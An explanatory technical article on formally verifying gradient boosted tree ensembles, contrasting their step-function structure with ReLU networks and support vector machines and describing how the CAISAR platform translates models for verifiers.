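# Gradient boosting machines in formal verification: why they are handled separately from neural networks

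## What is a gradient boosting machine, and what does it mean to verify one?

A gradient boosting machine, also called boosted trees, is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. These models are mostly used on tables, where each row describes one case and the model predicts something about it, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, noted that most research on verifying machine-learning models dealt with neural networks, and boosted trees are still usually verified with separate tools. Whether they need separate tools depends partly on what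 a boosted model computes and what a proof about it has to cover.

### Trees and their sum

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node compares one input feature (one column of the table) with a fixed number called the threshold, and the answer decides which branch the input takes. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds a number called the leaf value, and the tree returns the value of the leaf the input reaches. Some trees combine several features in one question, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that the standard software normally uses one feature per node.

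Under this restriction, an input reaches a given leaf if it meets a list of conditions, each requiring one feature to be below a threshold or not below it. Together the conditions define a box, with one interval per feature. A tree's boxes don't overlap, they cover the whole input space, and the output is constant inside each one.

Here is a small boosted model with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three trees:

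- $T_1$ returns +1 if $x_1 < 4$, and −2 otherwise.
- $T_2$ returns −2 if $x_1 < 6$, and +1.5 otherwise.
- $T_3$ returns +3 if $x_2 \ge 8$. If $x_2$ is lower than that, it returns +0.5 when $x_1 < 5$ and −0.5 when $x_1 \ge 5$.

A boosted model with $B$ trees computes the score

$$F(x) = c + \sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(x),$$

where $c$ is a constant, the starting guess that the trees then correct. In the three-tree example $c = 0$. For the input (3, 3), meaning $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 3$, the trees return +1, −2 and +0.5, so the score is −0.5.

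When there are two classes, the sign of the score can determine the class, with positive scores giving the positive class and negative scores the negative class. Many models first pass the score through a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives a toy loan model of this type, in which three trees assign 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72 to an applicant aged 40 with an income of 500. The sum is 2.27, which the sigmoid maps to about 0.91, and since that exceeds one half, the model puts the applicant in the positive class. The sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when the score exceeds zero, so a verifier that needs only the class can drop the sigmoid and work with the sum. With more than two classes, the model usually computes one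 boosted sum per class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

Training grows the trees one at a time. The algorithm fits each new tree to the current sum's remaining errors, using the gradient of an error measure (hence the name), then adds the tree to the sum. The trees tend to be shallow, typically 2 to 10 questions deep according to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani. A tree has at most 4 leaves at depth 2 and 1,024 at depth 10. A boosted model handles complicated patterns by using more trees.

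A verifier's input is the finished sum, so how the trees were trained is irrelevant. A random forest is also made of decision trees, but its trees don't correct one another. Each one trains on its own random portion of the data, and the forest averages their outputs. Although gradient boosting machines and random forests are trained very differently, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the finished functions as differing only after the addition, when the forest divides by the number of trees. Verification papers therefore often treat both as "tree ensembles".

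### Current uses

The best-known implementations of gradient boosting are the software libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. They were the default choice for tabular data for years, but that is now contested. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three, run at default settings, with several neural networks and with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. On 1,815 datasets, the best boosted model came first in 31.6% of cases, the best neural network in 33.9% and TabPFN in 34.5%. The selection of datasets probably favors TabPFN a little, because it includes only tables small enough for TabPFN to process. Boosted trees did relatively well where the features had lopsided distributions, as one would expect, because they compare values with thresholds, and those comparisons depend on the order of the values and not on how far apart they are.

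The older methods look stronger on larger tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers 142 datasets with up to a million training rows and reports that pretrained models like TabPFN match or beat the rest up to about 100,000 rows. Tree-based models and conventionally trained neural networks still lead on larger datasets and on "grouped" data, where the model has to make predictions for a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from the training set.

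The clearest evidence of deployment comes from finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of reported AI use cases. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, came second with 10%. Those figures are two years old, and the gap may well have narrowed. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. Models based on decision trees were a main tool at those banks for both credit scoring and fraud detection, though the supervisors caution that the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about the whole sector.

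None of the 13 banks in those workshops lets a model keep learning after deployment, so the fixed sum that a verifier would analyse is also the one that runs. People usually make the credit decision with the model's score in front of them, but ECB Banking Supervision notes that banks sometimes fully automate small retail loans. A proof about the score would presumably be most useful for those loans, since nobody reviews the individual case. In fraud detection, the security application in this group, a proof would be useful for a different reason. A fraudster has an incentive to look for a small change to a transaction that changes the model's classification.

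### Local robustness, and what counts as a proof

Small changes to an input can change a boosted model's prediction. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on photographs of traffic signs. Altering pixel values by up to 3 steps on a scale of 256, a barely visible change, made the model misread an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 30 km/h.

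The property that rules this out is local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if no input within that distance receives a different class:

$$\text{for every } x': \quad \max_i |x_i - x'_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x).$$

Distance here means the largest change to any single feature, so an attacker may shift every feature at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. Other measures are possible, such as the sum of all the changes. An input $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ that the model assigns to another class is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

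This definition of robustness is weaker than the word might suggest, because it covers only the neighbourhood of one input and does not require the predicted class there to be correct. Einziger and colleagues get something like a score for the whole model by measuring what share of a set of inputs meets the definition. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who approach the subject from aviation, warn that robustness is generally not enough to show that a system is safe, because safety engineers usually have richer requirements.

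Testing can refute local robustness, but it can't prove it when a feature ranges over a continuum, because infinitely many inputs always remain untested. Verification has to cover all of them, and a successful run ends in either a proof or a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness is essential because a "proof" from an unsound tool is only strong evidence that the property holds. Many useful tools are incomplete, sometimes returning "don't know", because this makes them much faster.

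Verification methods come mostly from other parts of computer science. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula with arithmetic true. The formula can describe the model together with a counterexample, so the property holds if no values work. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers, and can search for the highest score within the permitted distance. Abstract interpretation runs the model on a set of inputs at once and computes an over-approximation of the possible results.

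### The three-tree example, solved

The earlier input (3, 3) has a score of −0.5 and is classified as negative. Can changing each feature by at most 3.5 make the score positive? Each feature can now take any value from −0.5 to 6.5.

A quick attempt is to find the highest leaf value that some permitted input can reach in each tree, then add these values up. $T_1$ can return +1. $T_2$ can return +1.5, because $x_1$ may rise to 6 or more. $T_3$ can't return +3, because $x_2$ stays below 8, so its highest value is +0.5. The total is 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. This is about the crudest form of abstract interpretation, but it is sound because the true score can never exceed the sum of the separate maxima. A negative total would therefore have proved that the score is negative for every permitted input, but a total of 3 neither proves nor disproves this.

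The trouble is that no input produces that 3. $T_1$ returns +1 only if $x_1$ is below 4, and $T_2$ returns +1.5 only if $x_1$ is at least 6. An exact answer has to respect the fact that all three trees receive the same input, and for so small a model one can simply list every case:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | below 8 | +1 | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
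| 4 to below 5 | below 8 | −2 | −2 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 to below 6 | below 8 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 6 or more | below 8 | −2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| below 4 | 8 or more | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| 4 to below 6 | 8 or more | −2 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| 6 or more | 8 or more | −2 | +1.5 | +3 | +2.5 |

Each row is an output configuration, which is a set of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach. Only the rows with $x_2$ below 8 lie within the permitted distance, and the highest score among them is −0.5, the same as the original input's score. So the model is locally robust at (3, 3) for a distance of 3.5.

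The table also gives the exact limit of the model's robustness. A positive score requires $x_2$ to be at least 8, and raising $x_2$ from 3 to 8 while leaving $x_1$ unchanged gives a score of +2. The nearest counterexample is therefore (3, 8), at distance 5. The tree-by-tree sum stops working at distance 3, where $x_1$ can first reach 6 and $T_2$ can first return +1.5. At distances from 3 up to but not including 5, the model is robust but the tree-by-tree sum can't prove it, so the method is incomplete.

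At a distance of exactly 5, the verdict depends on whether the definition of robustness includes the limit itself. The definition above does, so (3, 8) is a permitted input and the model fails. Einziger and colleagues define robustness with "less than" instead of "at most", which would let the model pass, although the formula they give to their solver uses "at most". The difference matters more for a boosted model than for a model with a smooth output, because a boosted model's score jumps at its thresholds.

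Suppose the permitted change were 5.05 instead. Counterexamples would then exist, but only where $x_2$ is between 8 and 8.05, and they would take up about 0.4% of the permitted region. A hundred tests at random points would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. Checking every case on the list would always find them, because the list is complete.

Listing every combination of leaves is impractical for realistic models. The three trees have 2, 2 and 3 leaves, so there are 12 ways to pick one leaf from each, and 5 of the 12 are contradictory. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have $64^{100}$ combinations, a number with 181 digits. When the trees share features, as they normally do, most of these combinations are contradictory too, but a complete verifier still needs a way to rule out many at once.

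## How do boosted trees differ in structure from neural networks and support vector machines?

A boosted tree model uses comparisons to select a value from each tree, then adds these values to get its score, whereas neural networks and support vector machines compute their scores with continuous arithmetic. This difference affects how a verifier can follow a whole set of inputs through the model, as it must.

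### The three functions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Much of the verification research concerns ReLU networks, where ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is the function $\max(0, z)$. Layer $k$ takes the previous layer's output $x^{(k-1)}$ and computes

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad x^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}).$$

The matrix $W^{(k)}$ and the vector $b^{(k)}$ are learned in training, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The first step is an affine map, meaning weighted sums plus constants. Both steps are continuous, so the whole network is continuous and its score never jumps. The network is also piecewise linear, because only affine maps remain once you fix which entries are positive and which are zero.

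A support vector machine (SVM) compares the input with stored training examples. It needs only some of the training set for this, the "support vectors", which is why scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a page in the manual of a popular Python library, describes the method as memory efficient. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give the formula for two classes, here in slightly simpler notation:

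$$g(x) = i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k_1} c_{1,\ell}\,K(x, s_{1,\ell}) \;-\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{k_2} c_{2,\ell}\,K(x, s_{2,\ell}).$$

Here $s_{1,\ell}$ and $s_{2,\ell}$ are the support vectors of the two classes, the $c$'s are learned coefficients and $i$ is a constant called the intercept. A positive $g(x)$ means class 1 and a negative one means class 2. The kernel $K$ compares two points. A linear kernel multiplies them feature by feature and adds up the products, and a polynomial kernel raises such a sum to a power. The radial basis function kernel is close to 1 when the points are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

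With a linear kernel, the sums reduce to a single weight $w_j$ per feature. Verification is then trivial, because the lowest score within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is exactly $g(x) - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. The other kernels don't reduce this way, though $g$ is still continuous.

For more than two classes, Alberti and colleagues use a one-versus-one vote. Each pair of classes has its own coefficients and intercept, the sign of $g$ decides which class wins the pair, and the class with the most wins is the prediction. With ten classes there are 45 pairs, and each class wins from 0 to 9 of them. Classes can tie, so a precise robustness property also needs a tie-breaking rule.

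A boosted model is a step function, so its score is constant within a region and jumps at a threshold. In the three-tree example, the score is −0.5 at (3, 7.999) and +2 at (3, 8), and no input gives a score between those two values.

| | ReLU network | Support vector machine | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Chained affine maps and $\max(0, z)$ | Weighted kernel comparisons plus an intercept | Constant plus one leaf value per tree |
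| Shape | Continuous, piecewise linear | Continuous; a flat plane or a curved surface | Piecewise constant, with jumps |
| Possible scores | A continuum | A continuum, or whole numbers after a vote | A finite list |
| Main operations | Matrix multiplication, maximum | Multiplication, kernel function, sign | Comparison, branching, addition |

Random forests are also step functions. Some forests average their trees' outputs, and others let each tree vote for a class. Voting can change the result. At (3, 3) the three example trees return +1, −2 and +0.5, so a majority vote would give the positive class although the sum is negative. A vote is still a sum if each leaf value is a vote for one class. Forests usually have deeper trees than boosted models, and they can take longer to verify even at equal size. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani verified models that predict vehicle collisions, 25 trees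 with a maximum depth of 10 took 286 seconds as a forest and 69 seconds as a boosted model.

Dividing a forest's sum by the number of trees preserves order, so bounds on the sum carry over to the average. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extend this argument to softmax, the function that turns the scores of several classes into probabilities, because it is "monotonic". This seems to be a mistake, because a class's probability rises with its own score but falls when another class's score rises. For example, if two classes can each score anywhere from 0 to 1, applying softmax to both minima or both maxima gives each class a probability of 0.5, but scores of 1 and 0 give the first class 0.73. The mistake is harmless if you only check that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, as in their example, and comparing the sums directly avoids it.

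### Boxes and output configurations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the boxes for all of a tree's leaves in one pass from the root down. The root's box is the whole input space, and each threshold splits the current box's interval for one feature in two and leaves the other intervals unchanged. In the three-tree example, the leaf of $T_3$ with value −0.5 has the box $x_1 \ge 5$, $x_2 < 8$.

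Two leaves overlap if their boxes share at least one input. Checking this takes little computation, because the common part of several boxes is either empty or another box. For each feature, the common part runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit, and it is empty if nothing lies between those limits for some feature. The leaves of an output configuration always have a non-empty common box, and the score is constant throughout it. The term "output configuration" comes from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020). Other papers call much the same object by names such as "leaf tuple" or "path combination".

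Here are all 12 ways to choose one leaf from each tree in the example, with leaves identified by their values. The first seven are the output configurations from the earlier table, and the last five are the contradictory combinations:

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | Common box | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | +3 | $x_1 < 4$, $x_2 \ge 8$ | +2 |
| +1 | −2 | +0.5 | $x_1 < 4$, $x_2 < 8$ | −0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | +3 | $4 \le x_1 < 6$, $x_2 \ge 8$ | −1 |
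| −2 | −2 | +0.5 | $4 \le x_1 < 5$, $x_2 < 8$ | −3.5 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.5 | $5 \le x_1 < 6$, $x_2 < 8$ | −4.5 |
| −2 | +1.5 | +3 | $x_1 \ge 6$, $x_2 \ge 8$ | +2.5 |
| −2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | $x_1 \ge 6$, $x_2 < 8$ | −1 |
| +1 | −2 | −0.5 | none: $x_1 < 4$ and $x_1 \ge 5$ | (−1.5) |
| +1 | +1.5 | +3 | none: $x_1 < 4$ and $x_1 \ge 6$ | (+5.5) |
| +1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | none: $x_1 < 4$ and $x_1 \ge 6$ | (+3) |
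| +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | none: $x_1 < 4$ and $x_1 \ge 6$ | (+2) |
| −2 | +1.5 | +0.5 | none: $x_1 \ge 6$ and $x_1 < 5$ | (0) |

No input can produce the sums in parentheses, which include the two largest numbers in the table. A method that ignores the contradictions would put the model's maximum at 5.5 instead of the correct 2.5.

### What the jumps change

An attacker usually changes a neural network's output by computing the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, and moving the input in that direction. This doesn't work on boosted trees, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. (The gradient in "gradient boosting" is that of the training error with respect to the model's predictions.) Chen and colleagues point out that some attacks developed for networks still work on trees,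 because they need only the predicted class.

Boosted models also have no finite Lipschitz constant. This number measures how steep a function can get, and Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define it as

$$L = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{\|x - y\|},$$

the smallest number that the ratio of output change to input change never exceeds. Between (3, 7.999) and (3, 8), the three-tree score changes by 2.5 over a distance of 0.001, a ratio of 2,500. Moving the first point closer to the threshold makes the ratio as large as you like, so there is no limit.

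A ReLU network has a finite $L$, which allows a shortcut to a proof that isn't available for boosted trees. If the score is 2 and $L$ is 4, no input closer than 0.5 can change the sign. The bound is useful only when $L$ is small. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tight proofs for Euclidean (straight-line) distance had so far been restricted to networks trained to keep this constant low.

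The jumps can be strange in practice. Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to estimate how likely a breast mass is to be malignant. With the other features fixed at certain values, the estimate falls sharply and then rises again within a tiny range of one measurement of cell shape. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

However, piecewise constancy makes the search finite, because the inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ reach only finitely many output configurations. Chen and colleagues therefore check whether any reachable configuration has a positive sum, instead of whether any input has a positive score. Finding the nearest input in a given configuration is also easy. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) shows that the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of features, for more than one measure of distance.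 From (3, 3), reaching the configuration with score +2.5 requires changes of 3 and 5, a distance of 5 by the largest change and about 5.83 by the Euclidean measure.

Boosted trees and ReLU networks both give the verifier a finite number of cases to check, though the search can become enormous for either. A ReLU network has one linear piece for each feasible pattern of positive and zero units, so 50 units that could be either positive or zero can produce up to $2^{50}$ patterns. Each case takes less work for trees, because the verifier only has to intersect some intervals and add the leaf values, whereas the score still varies within one piece of a network and the verifier has to solve a linear optimisation problem.

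### Where intervals lose precision

Given only an interval for each feature, a verifier can compute exactly which values a single tree can return. The permitted inputs form a box, and some of them reach a leaf exactly when that box overlaps the leaf's box. For example, when both features lie between −0.5 and 6.5, $T_3$ can return only +0.5 or −0.5.

The verifier loses precision when it adds trees whose ranges it has computed separately, as in the earlier tree-by-tree sum. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a minimal example in which $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Interval subtraction puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. Adding the separate ranges of $T_1$ and $T_2$ likewise treats the copies of $x_1$ in the two trees as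 unrelated. This happens only once per model, at the final sum, but the loss can be large when there are hundreds of trees.

A verifier can avoid the loss by analysing each tree separately within each box produced by the trees before it. In the example, $T_1$ splits the input space into 2 boxes, $T_2$ increases that to 3 and $T_3$ to 7, one for each of the seven configurations. The intervals then stay exact, but the number of boxes grows. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a verifier called Silva that represents sets of inputs with intervals and is nevertheless sound and complete for ensembles whose nodes each test one feature.

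In a network, the dependency problem can recur at every layer. Take an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a small network:

- Layer 1 computes $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$.
- Layer 2 computes $g_1 = \max(0, h_1 + h_2)$ and $g_2 = \max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 0.5)$.
- The output is $g_1 - 2g_2$.

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ equals $|x|$, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ between 0 and 1 each, but it bounds their sum between 0 and 2 because it ignores that only one of them can be positive at a time. This gives $g_1$ a range of 0 to 2, $g_2$ a range of 0 to 1.5, and the output a range of −3 to 2. Even with the correct range for $h_1 + h_2$, the second layer alone would have widened the output range to −1 to 1, and the rest of the error comes from the first layer.

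Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for a dataset of three points on a line, every ReLU network that classifies the points has some true robustness property that interval arithmetic can't prove. A single decision tree with two thresholds can also classify such points, and interval reasoning is exact for that tree.

Modern network verifiers get tighter bounds than plain intervals by carrying linear expressions in the input from layer to layer. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that this introduces no error as long as the layers are linear. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign still needs an approximation. In the small network above, the line $(x+1)/2$ lies on or above $h_1$ and $(1-x)/2$ lies on or above $h_2$. The two lines add up to 1, which is the correct maximum of $h_1 + h_2$.

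Larger networks are harder to verify. Chiu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a verifier's bounds can be loose. The verifier encloses the possible inputs to a layer's ReLUs in a simpler, larger shape, and then it bounds the ReLUs themselves with linear functions that may not fit tightly. Their method reduces both problems, but approximation error from earlier layers still carries over. On five image-classification networks, it raised the share of inputs with a proof by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

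### Branches, gaps and units

Some of the differences have more to do with software than mathematics. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) verifies an XGBoost model that predicts whether ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Kumar wrote each tree as nested if-then-else expressions, and the 100 trees had 2,380 leaves in total. Neural network verifiers mostly take a graph of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) as input. ONNX, the common file format for these graphs, includes an "If" operator, but Alberti and colleagues report that existing verifiers rarely support it and that it often forces them to split the problem into cases.

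Small numerical details matter more for trees than for networks, because rounding a threshold can send an input to a different leaf, whereas rounding in a network usually shifts the score slightly. Kumar therefore converted all thresholds and inputs to the 32-bit precision that XGBoost uses, and checked every counterexample against the real model. An encoding must also match the model when an input exactly equals a threshold. Kumar's encoding sends such an input right, while Chen and colleagues' definition sends it left. XGBoost stores the constant $c$ separately from the exported trees, and leaving it out shifts every score.

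Tabular data often has missing values. Neural networks and SVMs normally need these filled in first, but XGBoost stores a default branch at each node for rows that lack the feature it tests. "Missing" is therefore an extra value outside every interval. If a verifier encodes only the threshold comparisons, its proofs don't cover rows with missing values.

Devos and colleagues handle yes-or-no features with a threshold of 0.5. A feature with several categories, such as an applicant's region, can be split into several yes-or-no columns, but the user must then add the constraint that exactly one is "yes". Without it, the verifier may return a counterexample in which the applicant lives in two regions. Some libraries, including LightGBM, also allow a node to test whether a category belongs to a set. A box must then use a set of permitted categories for that feature instead of an interval.

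Units are simpler to handle with trees than with networks. Networks need normalised inputs, and Alberti and colleagues note that the rescaling normally happens outside the network, so the property an expert writes can differ from the one the verifier checks. Tree thresholds can stay in the original units. For example, one of Kumar's properties concerns groundwater deeper than 5 metres, and the formula uses that value directly. Scaling still matters for local robustness, because a single $\varepsilon$ for all features makes little sense if one is in metres and another is a percentage. One solution is to put every feature on the same scale. Chen and colleagues rescaled their data to the range from 0 to 1, although their stated reason was to make distances comparable between datasets.

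### Does discontinuity rule out network methods?

Chen and colleagues treat trees separately because, they write, tree-based models are "non-continuous step functions", so existing network verification techniques "cannot be directly applied". They are right that these models are step functions. Every ReLU network is continuous, so if a boosted model has jumps, no ReLU network can match it at every input.

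The conclusion still needs testing, and it depends heavily on the word "directly". The efficient network methods of 2019 mostly worked by relaxing activation functions such as ReLU, which trees don't have. But "network techniques" is a broad category, and MILP and SMT solvers had already verified both networks and tree ensembles by then. Network tools can also handle some models whose output jumps. The SVM's one-versus-one vote jumps whenever a pair changes winner, but Alberti and colleagues translate it into a graph that a network verifier accepts. The obvious test is to translate a boosted model in the same way and measure how much precision and speed are lost.

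## How does the CAISAR platform handle networks, support vector machines and boosted trees?

CAISAR, the platform in which Alberti and colleagues translated SVMs into graphs, accepts all three types of model. It converts networks and SVMs into a shared internal form but handles boosted trees separately. CAISAR translates a model and a property into something an existing verifier accepts, and the verifier does the proving. CEA-List, a French public research institute, develops the platform as open-source software, and its users include the Technical University of Dortmund and a laboratory at the University of Edinburgh.

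### One specification for many verifiers

Verifiers differ in the files they read, the operations they support and the properties they can express. Translating three types of model directly for nine verifiers takes up to 27 translators, one for each pair. With a common intermediate form, you need 12, one into the form for each type of model and one out of it for each verifier. Compilers use the same arrangement to support many programming languages on many processors.

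Alberti and colleagues list nine tools for CAISAR. Four are neural network verifiers (α-β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum), and three are general SMT solvers (CVC5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo). The other two are SAVer, which verifies SVMs, and AIMOS, which tests models but doesn't prove anything about them. Linking three model types to nine tools separately would take 27 connections, against 12 through a shared platform, but not every tool suits every model, so the real saving is smaller.

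The user writes the property in WhyML, the language of Why3, an older platform for proving that ordinary programs are correct. CAISAR adds commands for loading a model from a file and applying it to a vector. The user can then write local robustness almost as it is defined mathematically, except that the specification compares the model's output with the dataset label and accepts an input whose labelled class ties for the top score. CAISAR replaces the vectors with their individual entries, evaluates whatever it can in advance, and uses Why3 to generate the formulas that a verifier must prove.

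The main input language of network verifiers is VNN-LIB, the property format of the competition VNN-COMP. A VNN-LIB file constrains the inputs and outputs of a single network with linear inequalities. It cannot express a comparison between two networks, or a calculation applied to the input before it reaches the network. CAISAR gets around this by moving part of the property into the network. For example, to prove that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than $\delta$, it builds one larger network that feeds the same input to both and compares their outputs. The remaining property is a simple bound on the larger network's output, which VNN-LIB can express.

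Verifiers can't settle every property that can be stated. When Alberti and colleagues tried this comparison of two networks, every verifier ran out of time. They also fed one network's output into another and asked whether the final class was robust. PyRAT and nnenum ran for an hour without an answer, and only Marabou's Python version reached a verdict, finding the property false.

Merging models would be useful for boosted trees too. A bank that wants to replace a boosted credit model with a neural network might want a proof that the two scores stay close for every applicant. CAISAR's method works only if both models are in its common form.

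### The graph in the middle

The common form is the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR), a directed acyclic graph, which means that data flow through it without looping back. Each node describes an operation, the shapes of its input and output tensors, and the type of computation. Most of the operations come from version 8 of the ONNX format and version 13 of its operator set.

CAISAR can read networks from ONNX and NNet files, and SVMs from a format compatible with scikit-learn. It can write the finished graph as an ONNX model, with the property in an accompanying VNN-LIB file. For SMT solvers, it writes the network as a logical formula in SMT-LIB, their standard language, of which VNN-LIB is a subset. Release 0.2 added the translation into SMT-LIB, which the developers had tested with CVC5 at the time, according to the announcement in OCaml Weekly News (2023).

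CAISAR's *Module Nir.Node* lists 36 node types in release 5.0. Most are ordinary parts of a neural network, such as matrix multiplication, convolution, ReLU and softmax. Others rearrange tensors, such as "Gather", which picks out entries, and "Concat", which joins tensors. The "Sign" node returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input. The list has no node for "If", "less than" or a decision tree.

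### Turning a support vector machine into a graph

An SVM doesn't look much like a network when you write it as a sum over stored examples. Collecting the stored examples into a matrix changes that. In matrix notation, the translation of Alberti and colleagues amounts to this:

$$k = f(Sx), \qquad g = Dk + i, \qquad p = [\,g > 0\,], \qquad v = Vp + w.$$

The graph starts with the kernel. Each row of $S$ is a support vector, so $Sx$ contains the dot product of the input with every support vector, and the function $f$ turns these products into kernel values. For a linear kernel $f$ does nothing, and for a polynomial kernel it raises each entry to a power. The radial basis function kernel needs squared distances, which you can also compute from dot products because $\|x-s\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot s + \|s\|^2$.

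The next step compares the classes in pairs. Each row of $D$ holds the learned coefficients for one pair, with a minus sign for the support vectors of one of the two classes. Adding the intercepts $i$ gives one score per pair.

The graph then records a 1 in $p$ for each positive score and a 0 for each of the others. NIR can't compare numbers directly, so the graph adds 1 to the output of a Sign node and halves the result, which gives the same values except when a score is exactly 0. Alberti and colleagues ignore that case because its probability is negligible. That argument is slightly odd in verification, where a proof is supposed to cover improbable inputs too.

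Finally, the matrix $V$ and the constants $w$ count each class's votes, one for each pair it wins. Take three classes A, B and C, with pair scores of 0.7 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 1.1 for B against C. A gets two votes, B gets one and C gets none. If A's score against C were −0.2 instead, C would win that pair and each class would have one vote.

Written this way, the SVM is a small network with two hidden layers, in which the kernel function and the positivity check replace ReLU. The graph computes the same function as the original SVM, except for rounding and when a score is zero, so any further loss of precision must come from the verifier.

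### What the common form costs

Alberti and colleagues tested the translation on an SVM with a linear kernel that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They checked local robustness at ten images, once with SAVer and once with PyRAT, which received the translated graph from CAISAR. Both tools gave the same verdict for every image, with the model robust at eight and not robust at the other two. SAVer took between 35 and 53 milliseconds per image, while PyRAT through CAISAR took between 18.6 and 22.0 seconds, about 450 times as long on average.

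The agreement is reassuring, but it covers only ten images. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the package for reproducing the experiments, includes 100 images, but its script uses ten by default. A linear kernel is also the easiest case, because a verifier only has to check that the predicted class wins all nine of its comparisons at their lowest possible scores. PyRAT took nearly the same time on each image, whether or not the model was robust there, so most of the 20 seconds was probably fixed overhead and not a difficult search.

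SAVer can only check robustness, and Alberti and colleagues doubt that it is still maintained. The slow route can check other properties, and it uses a verifier that is still actively developed.

The platform's generality also made neural networks harder to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and researchers have long used ten properties of these networks as a benchmark. Alberti and colleagues had CAISAR build the rescaling of the inputs into the graph, so that they could verify the properties in physical units, as experts write them. PyRAT had proved six of the ten properties with the usual rescaled inputs. With the rescaling inside the graph, it proved only two and ran out of time on the others. This is partly because CAISAR's edits add many nodes that each process a single number, whereas network verifiers work best on large tensors. A decision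 tree broken up into single comparisons would presumably have the same problem.

Running several verifiers on one specification exposed a fault in Marabou's Python version, which reported counterexamples to three of the properties in physical units, although none should exist. Someone who had used only that version would have had little reason to doubt the result, but nnenum proved all three properties.

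CAISAR's developers say it works with verifiers without modifying them. However, the paper's artifact includes small patches for Marabou and nnenum that remove restrictions on the networks these verifiers accept. According to the artifact's documentation, this "somewhat contradicts our claim", but the patches don't affect how the two tools reason.

### The separate pipeline for boosted trees

Alberti and colleagues devote one sentence to how CAISAR handles boosted trees: "Gradient boosting machines are currently handled via a separate pipeline." Another version of the paper uses "parsed through" instead of "handled via". They give no reason for the separate pipeline, and none of their experiments involves a boosted model. Elsewhere, they list XGBoost models among those CAISAR supports.

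The source code gives a better idea of what the pipeline does. Bobot (2023), in *Add xgboost transformation in caisar*, added a command called "verify-xgboost" on 8 February 2023 and labelled it experimental. It takes two files, a model and a dataset, and goes through these steps:

1. It reads the JSON file in which XGBoost saves a model. The file stores each tree as a set of arrays, which give every node's feature, threshold and children. A child number of −1 marks a leaf, whose value sits in the same array as the thresholds.
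2. It rebuilds each tree as a nested structure of splits and leaves.
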